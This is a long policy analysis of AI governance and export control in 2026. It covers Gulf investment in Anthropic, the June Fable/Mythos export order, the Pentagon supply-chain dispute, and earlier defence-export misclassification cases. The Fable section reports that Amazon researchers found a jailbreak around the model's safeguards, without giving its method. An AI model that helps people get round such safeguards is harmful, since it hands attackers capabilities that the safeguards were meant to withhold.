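Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported the first Qatari investment in Anthropic, at a valuation of $183 billion. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported the second. The estimate of MGX's contribution comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg before the deal closed, for *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026).

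If those people were right, MGX supplied less than a thirtieth of the February round. Even at the previous September's valuation, a billion dollars would have bought only about half of one per cent of the company, too little to outvote the other shareholders.

Anthropic's share structure makes control by an outside investor even less likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Amodei's distinction therefore holds for votes. A fund could still learn secrets without votes, but that depends on investment contracts that outsiders cannot see.

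It is weaker on soft power, for the reason Amodei gave. Both funds invested twice, which is the pattern that worried him. MGX has a further advantage because it owns part of OpenAI and xAI. It joined Anthropic's February round while working towards more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It could therefore put its next billion into a competitor if Anthropic displeased it. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* says that stakes in three leading developers put the fund "at a massive advantage".

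"Purely financial" also poorly describes a fund whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is a national security adviser. His other responsibilities include getting American chips and models into the Emirates. Unlike an ordinary pension fund, he would plainly have a use for influence over where Anthropic puts its computers.

Anthropic needed this money less than Amodei had feared. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion left. Compared with those sums, a few hundred million from MGX would not have decided whether Anthropic stayed at the frontier. Perhaps, as Amodei suspected, the Gulf funds would have given much more if Anthropic had agreed to build there, and Anthropic accepted less to keep the terms narrow. That would be to its credit, but it also means that the strongest argument for taking the money, that Anthropic could not keep up without it,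 looks doubtful in hindsight.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 probably reduced the funds' leverage further. The company can now sell shares to anyone, so one investor's refusal to join the next round matters less. But it still has about $800 billion of computing commitments, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing than that. If investors turned against AI companies, a state fund still willing to buy would become very important again.

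### A paper about authoritarian AI

Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, on 14 May 2026, shortly before news that MGX and Qatar had joined its $65 billion funding round. The paper describes two futures. In one, America tightens its controls on chips and democracies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, China's developers are close behind and authoritarian governments shape how the world uses AI.

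Biddle called the paper's omission of Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic a double standard, and added that the company seldom acknowledges the stake in public. The second criticism is a little unfair, since Anthropic named both funds when it announced its funding rounds, though the paper mentions neither.

Anthropic says it concentrates on China because no other country besides the United States has well-resourced laboratories chasing the frontier. The Emirates don't compare with China as a competitor. But Anthropic also says its concerns are with "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems", and the Emirates are authoritarian and have that access. This includes access to Anthropic's own models, which Microsoft said in November 2025 it was offering through its chips there. One could argue that the Emirates are not powerful enough to count, but Anthropic doesn't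 discuss this.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Gulf stakes shaped the paper. Anthropic recommended exporting more American AI to countries that might otherwise buy Chinese systems, which would suit G42. But it also asked for tighter rules on foreign data centres, because Chinese companies had trained leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Closing that gap would mean more checks on any foreign operator that rents out American chips, including G42, so a company writing to please Abu Dhabi would probably not have asked for it.

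The case that MGX bought Anthropic's silence is weak, because the stake was small, the focus on China has an obvious explanation, and one of the recommendations could cost the Emiratis money. The omission still weakened the paper. Washington has to decide whether to count friendly autocracies on the democratic side of this competition and give them matching access to chips and models, and Anthropic had a financial interest in the answer. If the paper had disclosed Anthropic's Gulf shareholders, readers would have known to check what it said on that question, which was almost nothing.

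### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. Buyers can sue over a false or misleading S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them, which they could not do over an essay.

The filing has 94 pages of risks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It treats China mainly as a business problem. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warned that Washington might restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese entities and that Beijing might retaliate against American models. New rules could shrink Anthropic's market, force it to add technical controls and stop it from serving customers with links to China. Anthropic also warned that strict regulation in the West could let competitors elsewhere move faster. In the May paper, by contrast, Anthropic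 called the prospect of Chinese leadership in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI.

These statements are compatible, because a policy can benefit a country while reducing a company's sales. Together, they make the paper somewhat more believable, because Anthropic had publicly asked the government to restrict Chinese access to American models and then told investors that it could lose customers because of such restrictions. It may still expect to gain more from weaker Chinese competitors than it loses in sales.

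Anthropic similarly told investors that its own safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic's essays mostly discuss AI's effects on the world, but this warning was about how politicians could harm the company.

Legal liability did not make Anthropic more forthcoming about danger in general. Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems with its models' behaviour as routine, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He follows AI risk closely and wants companies to speak plainly about it, so he was likely to be disappointed. But his reading fits Anthropic's incentives, because the company could be sued for a false statement, while a true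 but bland one carried little legal risk and was less likely to frighten investors.

The filing was more useful on specific facts about security. Besides the training delay to guard against weight theft, Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Leases on that scale mean Anthropic, like OpenAI, will depend heavily on equipment and buildings that other companies own, and its public essays gave readers little sense of this.

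Foreign shareholders are easier to overlook, and none of the ten main points that Mowshowitz drew from the filing concerns them. American rules generally require a company going public to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune reported in June, 5% of the whole company would have been worth about $48 billion, far more than the sums that MGX was discussing in February. A fund can therefore hold a stake worth billions without the company having to name it. The company would need to warn investors about the soft power that Amodei described to his employees only if that power threatened the share price.

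OpenAI will have more to explain if it goes public, which Parekh expects in 2027. By then it may have a leased data centre within range of Iranian missiles, a state oil company as a customer and new Gulf shareholders. If the Abu Dhabi site matters to its business, OpenAI will have to tell investors what a war could do to the site, and they will be able to sue if the disclosure is misleading.

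## When the government and the developer disagreed

The government is the obvious alternative to a developer judging its own deals. Officials are not supposed to profit from what they review, they read intelligence that companies never see, and they can stop a deal they think is dangerous. In 2026 the US government twice declared Anthropic's models a risk to national security, while Anthropic insisted that they were not. Both disputes were about models, not data centres or investors, but they are the best evidence so far of how officials judge risk when they overrule a frontier developer.

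### Three weeks in June

In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a few companies early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two new versions built on one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

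Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency believed a user could remove the safeguards.

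On 12 June officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

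Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 export law, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export lawyers doubted that it covers models that people use remotely.

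### How serious was the flaw?

Both sides agreed that users could get around the model's safeguards, but they disagreed about whether this jailbreak, a technique for doing so, mattered. Anthropic had said at the launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks.

Officials thought Anthropic had dismissed their warning about the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue, and that Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

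Anthropic gave the more detailed answer to the technical question. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, keeping Fable from Chinese hackers would not have denied them any new capability, at least for the tasks in Amazon's report.

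Anthropic had a strong interest in this answer because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its claim was unusually easy to check, because Anthropic named the models and the government could rerun the comparison. Anthropic chose to show Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta. She read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 other security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order, though some of them probably wanted the models for their own work.

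Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That would be powerful evidence if CAISI had published it, but the account comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted customers back at the time.

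Officials may also have worried about who could gain access to the models, which these tests could not settle. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a suspicion that a Chinese group had already gained access to Mythos.

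The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company which officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named, said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

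This part of the dispute is closer to a foreign deal, since it was about which counterparties Anthropic trusted. The company's comparison with weaker models doesn't address this concern, because a hostile government with full use of Mythos would not need to get around Fable's safeguards. Officials might have had secret evidence about the telecoms company, or only a suspicion, and the public can't tell which.

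### An order that proves little either way

Lutnick's withdrawal of the order after 18 days does not show whether the order was needed. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also made several promises to the government. Officials could therefore argue that Lutnick withdrew the order because it had worked.

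Both sides' first judgements look worse than their final ones. Anthropic initially treated the flaw as too minor to act on, yet it found a fix within three weeks. The new filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so a company that cared about its customers had a reason to resist it. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government had not objected. Officials either missed an important weakness before the launch or overreacted to a small one three days after it.

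The order was also poorly targeted. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners. Officials seem to have used export law, which reaches only foreigners, because it was the power they had. The order cut off allies who wanted to defend their networks, and the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that such restrictions also shut out safety institutes in other countries, which weakens the evidence about what the models can do.

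Resentment may have played a part too. "They screwed us," one official told Axios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that Anthropic might need only to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". If officials are quicker to warn about a company that annoys them, their warnings are weaker evidence about its products. A single case can't show how often this happens.

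Amazon's warning deserves more weight than most because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the government acted. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's models. An official explained that no other model reached the level of Mythos. At least five more companies contacted the administration before the order. Their names are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they were competitors.

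### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse. It also promised to put staff and computing power into joint research, and to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick added in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

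Early access should help the government judge a model, since its testers can look for weaknesses before millions of people use it. Anthropic's offer to lend computing power is more awkward, because government testers who come to rely on it may hesitate to offend the company, much as auditors tend to favor the clients who pay them.

Anthropic also began to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. These are sensible, and an agreed scale might have prevented the June dispute. But the flaw in Fable would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic had argued in its own defence. The companies are choosing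 what counts as a serious flaw in their own products, and Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that they had not at first included OpenAI.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The earlier dispute began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that wording. Amodei refused on 26 February.

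The administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from the court's opinion. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

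Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | Federal district court in San Francisco | The judge found one designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The judges upheld the other designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | The same appeals court | Anthropic asked all its judges to rehear the case |

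The San Francisco judge called the supply chain risk label "illegal and baseless", found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, and described the Pentagon's action as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not carry out tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

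Anthropic argues that this ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. In late November, Morse expected it to take this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

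The appeals court decided that the department had enough support for its fear, which is a much weaker finding than that Claude was dangerous. The Pentagon's worry was still reasonable. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker won't switch off a function during an operation, and many people would rather have elected officials than a private company decide how the country fights. But any supplier that insists on limits creates some of this risk, and the Pentagon could have dealt with it by ending the contract and buying from someone else. Forbidding its contractors to use Claude went further, and makes sense either as a precaution against hidden faults in the contractors' work or as a punishment.

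Officials' behaviour elsewhere makes the label harder to take at face value. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the dispute was still in court. After the June order, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) observed that one department considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use and another considered it too dangerous for foreigners. Both positions can be right, since a powerful tool from an unreliable supplier is a problem for its buyer and also for anyone the buyer's enemies might attack with it. But they show that "national security risk" can mean quite different things, so a listener needs to ask which one an official means.

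Anthropic's judgement looks better in this dispute than it did in June. Amodei had said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A seller who admits that his product isn't good enough for a paying customer is probably sincere, even if the company also gained admirers by refusing. His view of surveillance, however, rests mostly on values. The Pentagon could use engineering tests to measure how often Claude misidentifies a target, but not to decide how much of its citizens' data a government should analyse.

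### OpenAI's contract and its promises

On the night of 27 February, hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon covering classified networks. OpenAI said that the military would not use its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes decisions automatically. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, where it could maintain its own safeguards and keep its security-cleared staff involved.

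Many people wondered why the Pentagon would grant OpenAI the limits it was blacklisting Anthropic for seeking. The contract language OpenAI published suggested an answer. It permitted all lawful purposes and barred using the models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, and Anthropic had wanted limits that would hold regardless.

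Within days, after much criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that he had rushed the announcement. OpenAI's first assurance was therefore stronger than the contract's original wording. Readers could tell only because the company had published part of the contract, which it did not do for Stargate UAE. The full contract is still secret, and outsiders can't check whether the cloud safeguards have ever stopped anything.

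A later order makes the promises more doubtful. On 5 June, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. If OpenAI's limits went much further than existing law, the order would seem to cover its contract. OpenAI may have negotiated an exception, or its limits may constrain the Pentagon less than the company's announcement implied.

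### What officials stand to gain

The government also has interests in these judgements, and in the Gulf they include the business interests of the President's family. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who oversees G42 and chairs MGX, had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, for $500 million. They signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. MGX then used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. MGX's use of the currency became public in May 2025, the month Trump visited Abu Dhabi.

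The White House has denied any connection, and Trump said that his family handled the business and that he had not known of the investment. No public evidence shows that the money changed American chip policy, and the US government also had ordinary reasons to favour the Emirates, such as keeping them away from Chinese suppliers. But an official who reviews a licence for G42 works for a president whose family has done business with the man who oversees the company. That official has much the same conflict of interest as a developer's risk officer.

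The government may soon have a second interest, as a shareholder. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares through a national fund before it goes public, and that other leading AI companies would be asked to contribute to the fund. Altman has argued that this would let the public share in the profits of AI. Kahn adds that it could strengthen OpenAI's relationship with the administration and might head off a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to take as much as half of each company.

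If such a fund had held 5% of Anthropic in June, an export order that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the fund more than $480 million. The government already gains from profitable companies through taxes. A fund that owned equal shares of every developer would have little reason to favour one over another, but it would still have a reason to favour the whole industry over caution. If only OpenAI handed over shares, officials would also profit when they were stricter with its competitors.

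As a customer, the government wants capable models with few restrictions, which gives it a motive to overlook the risks of a compliant supplier and exaggerate those of a difficult one. The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic fits that pattern, though the Pentagon may have sincerely thought Anthropic's conditions were unsafe.

### A small bureau with a large job

Even an official with no interest in a deal needs time and staff to judge it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Many of the servers in the Chinese customs figures seem to have passed through Malaysia and Indonesia, which are both in that officer's region. In August 2025 Reuters reported that turmoil at the bureau had left thousands of licence applications waiting.

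Congress raised the bureau's budget by roughly a quarter for 2026, to about $235 million, which is still less than 1% of what Epoch AI thinks the Stargate UAE cluster will cost. At that size, the bureau can attach strict conditions to a licence for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it can't send many people to check whether the buyer complies. It will probably rely on logs and audits that the companies supply, so the government would depend partly on the developer's own assurances.

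Intelligence agencies make up for some of this. The NSA has skilled hackers and knows things about Chinese operations that no developer does. In June it judged a technical question within a day or so. It could probably judge the defences of a foreign data centre better than BIS. But its conclusions usually stay secret, and any that reach the public come through officials who have already chosen a policy.

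### A review with secret rules

Ten days before the June order, the Trump White House had created a gentler way to examine models. Its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber attacks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) says the agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

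Developers may then offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Nobody has to take part, and the order expressly creates no licence or permit, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

In practice the choice was less free, because officials had shown within two weeks that they could take a model offline. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners at the government's request. Kahn called this a licensing regime that the government denies having, with rules that officials invent as they go.

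The agencies met their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House still had not published the framework by 10 September. Keeping the tests secret is sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government. These reasons don't apply to a list of the models that officials have reviewed, or to the number they have asked a developer to delay. Without this information, the public can't tell whether a cleared model passed a demanding test or the government clears nearly everything.

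At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed further promises at the White House, including independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes this as a decision to stay with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The June review measures only what a model can do in a cyber attack, so a developer could pass it and then install the same model in a foreign building that no official has inspected.

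## Defence firms classifying their own exports

American defence companies have judged the security risk of their own exports for decades. The government decides which kinds of goods need a licence, and each company works out whether its products are among them. A company can avoid delay and trade with more countries by reading the rules in its own favour, so it has a conflict of interest much like an AI developer's. The State Department has published long accounts of the worst cases, which give outsiders far better evidence than they have about any AI deal.

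### How a company classifies an item

The State Department controls military goods, the technical data behind them and related services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which include the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other exports under looser rules.

A company's own staff, often engineers, check the munitions list first. Some entries name a type of weapon, while others cover any part "specially designed" for one. That phrase initially covers nearly every part made for a weapon, but the rules then release parts that pass one of several tests. One test releases a part if it has the same function and performance as a part in a civilian product already in production, and an equivalent shape and fit. The housing of a fighter's cockpit display might pass if an airliner used almost the same one.

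An item on the munitions list needs a State Department licence for nearly any destination, and even showing its drawings to a foreign colleague counts as an export. Whether an item on the Commerce Department's list needs a licence depends on the country, the buyer and the use. Items on neither list, which exporters call EAR99, can go to most buyers without a licence.

A company that is unsure how to classify an export can ask the State Department for a ruling, but it doesn't have to. An engineer who has misread a classification test and is confident in the answer has no reason to ask.

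When a company does apply for a licence, officials still depend on what it tells them. In October 2024 prosecutors charged the missile maker Raytheon with paying bribes abroad and wilfully leaving them out of its licence applications, according to ICE's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Foreign Bribery* (2024).

### Reporting your own violations

The government can't watch every shipment and email, so it rewards companies that report their own violations. Under the *Voluntary disclosures* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department may reduce the penalty for a company that comes forward, and it counts a failure to report against the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives credit only if the report arrives before the bureau or another agency has learned of the matter.

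BIS strengthened these incentives in 2023. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2023) explains that the bureau now settles minor cases within 60 days, treats deliberately hiding a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and gives companies credit for reporting others' violations. Competitors and business partners often know things that officials don't, so rewarding their tips makes hiding a violation riskier.

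A company that finds a violation has to weigh a fairly certain, moderate penalty for reporting it against the chance of a larger one if it says nothing and is caught. It may not report the violation if it thinks nobody else will find out. It also runs its own investigation, so it decides how thorough to be.

### The Long March crash

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed 22 seconds after take-off, destroying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures. They refused to cover the next launch until outsiders had reviewed China's explanation that a wire in the rocket's guidance system had broken.

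The Chinese state launch company asked a senior vice president at Loral, Wah Lim, to lead the review. He recruited colleagues, two engineers from the rival satellite maker Hughes, and experts from several other organisations, and named the group the Independent Review Committee. The group was not very independent, because both Loral and Hughes needed the insurers to be satisfied. Loral had to decide by 10 May whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket, and Hughes had one due to go up in July.

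Loral had no licence for the review. Two licences it had received early that year for other launches expressly ruled out discussing rocket failures with China. Loral had set up a security committee with the Defense Department when foreign investors owned 49% of its shares. On 11 April an outside member of that committee recommended that the State Department see any report before China did. Everyone at the meeting agreed, but nobody told Lim.

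Loral's technology control manager thought there was no time to get a licence. He told the engineers that they could ask questions and discuss anything already public. His advice was wrong, because expert help with a foreign rocket counts as a "defence service" even if it uses only public information.

The engineers met their Chinese counterparts in Palo Alto and then Beijing. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that they interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no American official present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. They doubted that a broken wire in the part China had blamed could explain the whole flight, and suggested other possible faults, including one in a part called the follow-up frame. They also recommended tests and better quality control.

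The committee's secretary faxed a draft of its report to China on 7 May and the final version on 10 May, the day Loral's export control manager told him not to send it without approval. About ten days later, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame, and they eventually traced the crash to it.

Loral came forward only after a Defense Department analyst read about the report in the trade paper *Space News* and phoned the company. On 15 May Loral's export control manager assured officials that the report had not gone to China. He apparently believed this, but learned five days later that it had. The State Department then asked Loral and Hughes for a full account. Neither company's "voluntary" disclosure would earn any credit under the test BIS uses today.

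### Disagreement about the harm

Loral told the State Department in June 1996 that its staff had acted in good faith and that harm to US interests "appears to have been minimal". Hughes concluded that its employees had made no unauthorised exports. Government agencies mostly took a more serious view, but they disagreed with one another.

| When | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | CIA | No concern about the spread of missile technology |
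| August 1996 | Defense Department | Potential for moderate harm |
| March 1997 | State Department | Could significantly improve the rocket's guidance system |
| May 1997 | Defense Department's technology security office | Likely to make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable |
| July 1998 | Team from several agencies | China may have found the fault sooner, and learned Western methods of diagnosis |

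The CIA had considered only whether the report would help China's ballistic missile programme, but its view still gives Loral's estimate some support. It also shows that officials with no commercial stake in satellite launches can reach very different conclusions from the same papers.

Loral defended itself publicly in May 1998, after the *New York Times* reported a criminal investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service, Loral said that the Chinese alone had found the cause, a "low-tech" problem with a solder joint, that its own engineers had conveyed no sensitive information, and that the committee existed to satisfy the insurers. But Loral admitted that it had given China the report before consulting the State Department, which violated its own policies.

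The insurers did demand a review, and a more reliable rocket would protect Chinese villagers as well as American satellites. But Loral's claim that the committee had agreed with China's explanation was misleading. The committee had challenged that explanation, and its doubts helped China more than anything else it provided.

A House select committee led by Christopher Cox investigated both companies and published its declassified findings in May 1999. It judged that China could adapt the guidance system for a planned road-mobile missile, although the interagency team thought this unlikely. The committee also examined Hughes's own reviews of launch failures in 1992 and 1995.

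After the American review, China reported 28 successful launches in a row by October 2003. This improvement is consistent with the committee's view, but Chinese engineers might have found the fault themselves.

### What Loral and Hughes paid

In January 2002 Loral settled for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. It paid $14 million in cash over seven years, without interest, and could spend the rest on its own compliance. Loral's *Justice Department Declines Further Action* put the cost of the fine at about four cents a share. The settlement was a tenth of the $200 million China had agreed in 1997 to pay for a single Loral satellite. The Justice Department dropped its investigation. According to WTTL's *Meeting Will Seek Backing for Code of Conduct on Missile Controls*, the State Department reached a separate settlement with Lim.

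In December 1998, the State Department began refusing to let Loral's satellite business export military items to China, and this probably cost the company more than the fine did. Other satellite makers were also hurt by stricter export rules, which Holland & Knight (2001), a law firm, traces to a 1998 law that moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

Hughes took longer to settle. In January 2003 a reporter asked what was wrong with helping insurers investigate a failed launch, and the spokesman for the State Department (2003) said the department had repeatedly warned against such investigations. Hughes settled two months later, together with Boeing, which had bought its satellite business. The State Department had brought 123 charges, which also covered the 1995 failure, and the penalty was $32 million.

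In a settlement almost seven years after Hughes's first denial, the two companies accepted that Hughes should have obtained licences, "notwithstanding Hughes' prior public comments to the contrary" (Boeing, 2003). They also acknowledged that such help could aid missile development.

### RTX and the wrong list

In August 2024 RTX, which makes the Tomahawk cruise missile, agreed to a $200 million penalty for 750 violations of export rules, all of which it had disclosed itself, according to the State Department (2024). The legal publisher JD Supra reports that most of the violations came from misclassification, mainly at Rockwell Collins, an aircraft electronics company. United Technologies bought Rockwell Collins in 2018 and merged with Raytheon to form RTX in 2020.

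Staff there had classified about 45 kinds of military wiring board as EAR99. They sent the technical data to Chinese companies and bought boards from them. The boards ended up in Air Force One, F-16 fighters and other military aircraft, and customers did not learn where they came from until months or years later. In another case, staff treated certain radio circuit cards as civilian products because a 2015 memo had discussed one day selling them commercially. Those sales never happened.

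RTX's errors seem to have been mostly honest. WTTL's *RTX*, which quotes the charging letter at length, reports that before 2017 some classifiers had no guidance on how to apply the test for parts with a civilian equivalent. The errors all loosened the controls, but this doesn't prove bias. A company that classifies a part too strictly breaks no rule and has nothing to disclose, so outsiders can't tell how often RTX's engineers did that.

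Trade managers at Raytheon, including some at its headquarters, knew that the missile division was misapplying the test and did not do enough about it. RTX also declined to check nearly 700 expired authorisations for past violations, partly because of the time and resources this would take, so the figure of 750 violations is probably an undercount.

The State Department had charged United Technologies with similar classification failures in 2012. Its oversight of the company ended in 2016, and similar violations followed. But the department said the company's later spending on compliance was critical in finding the new violations. A large number of disclosures can mean that a company is careless, has started looking properly, or both.

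### Boeing's 199 violations

Boeing settled charges of 199 export violations for $51 million in February 2024, according to the State Department's *U.S. Department of State Concludes $51 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024). The charges came from 24 voluntary disclosures. The department's charging letter sorted the violations into data that reached foreign employees and contractors, other unauthorised exports, and breaches of licence conditions. It had no category for wrong classification. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to Clifford Chance's *Sky High Penalty* (2024).

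Some of Boeing's export violations harmed national security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024). Boeing told AFP that most of the violations predated improvements it had made since 2020, and the State Department accepted this. KION reports that the department would otherwise have charged more violations or sought a higher penalty.

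BIS has since brought a smaller, unrelated case against Boeing that does not involve classification. The *Proposed Charging Letter* alleges that the company twice supplied information in support of a foreign boycott.

### The outside compliance official

All four settlements required a compliance official from outside the company, and all let the company spend part of the penalty on improving itself.

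| Settlement | Total penalty | Part for the company's own compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Loral, 2002 | $20 million | $6 million |
| Hughes and Boeing, 2003 | $32 million | $12 million |
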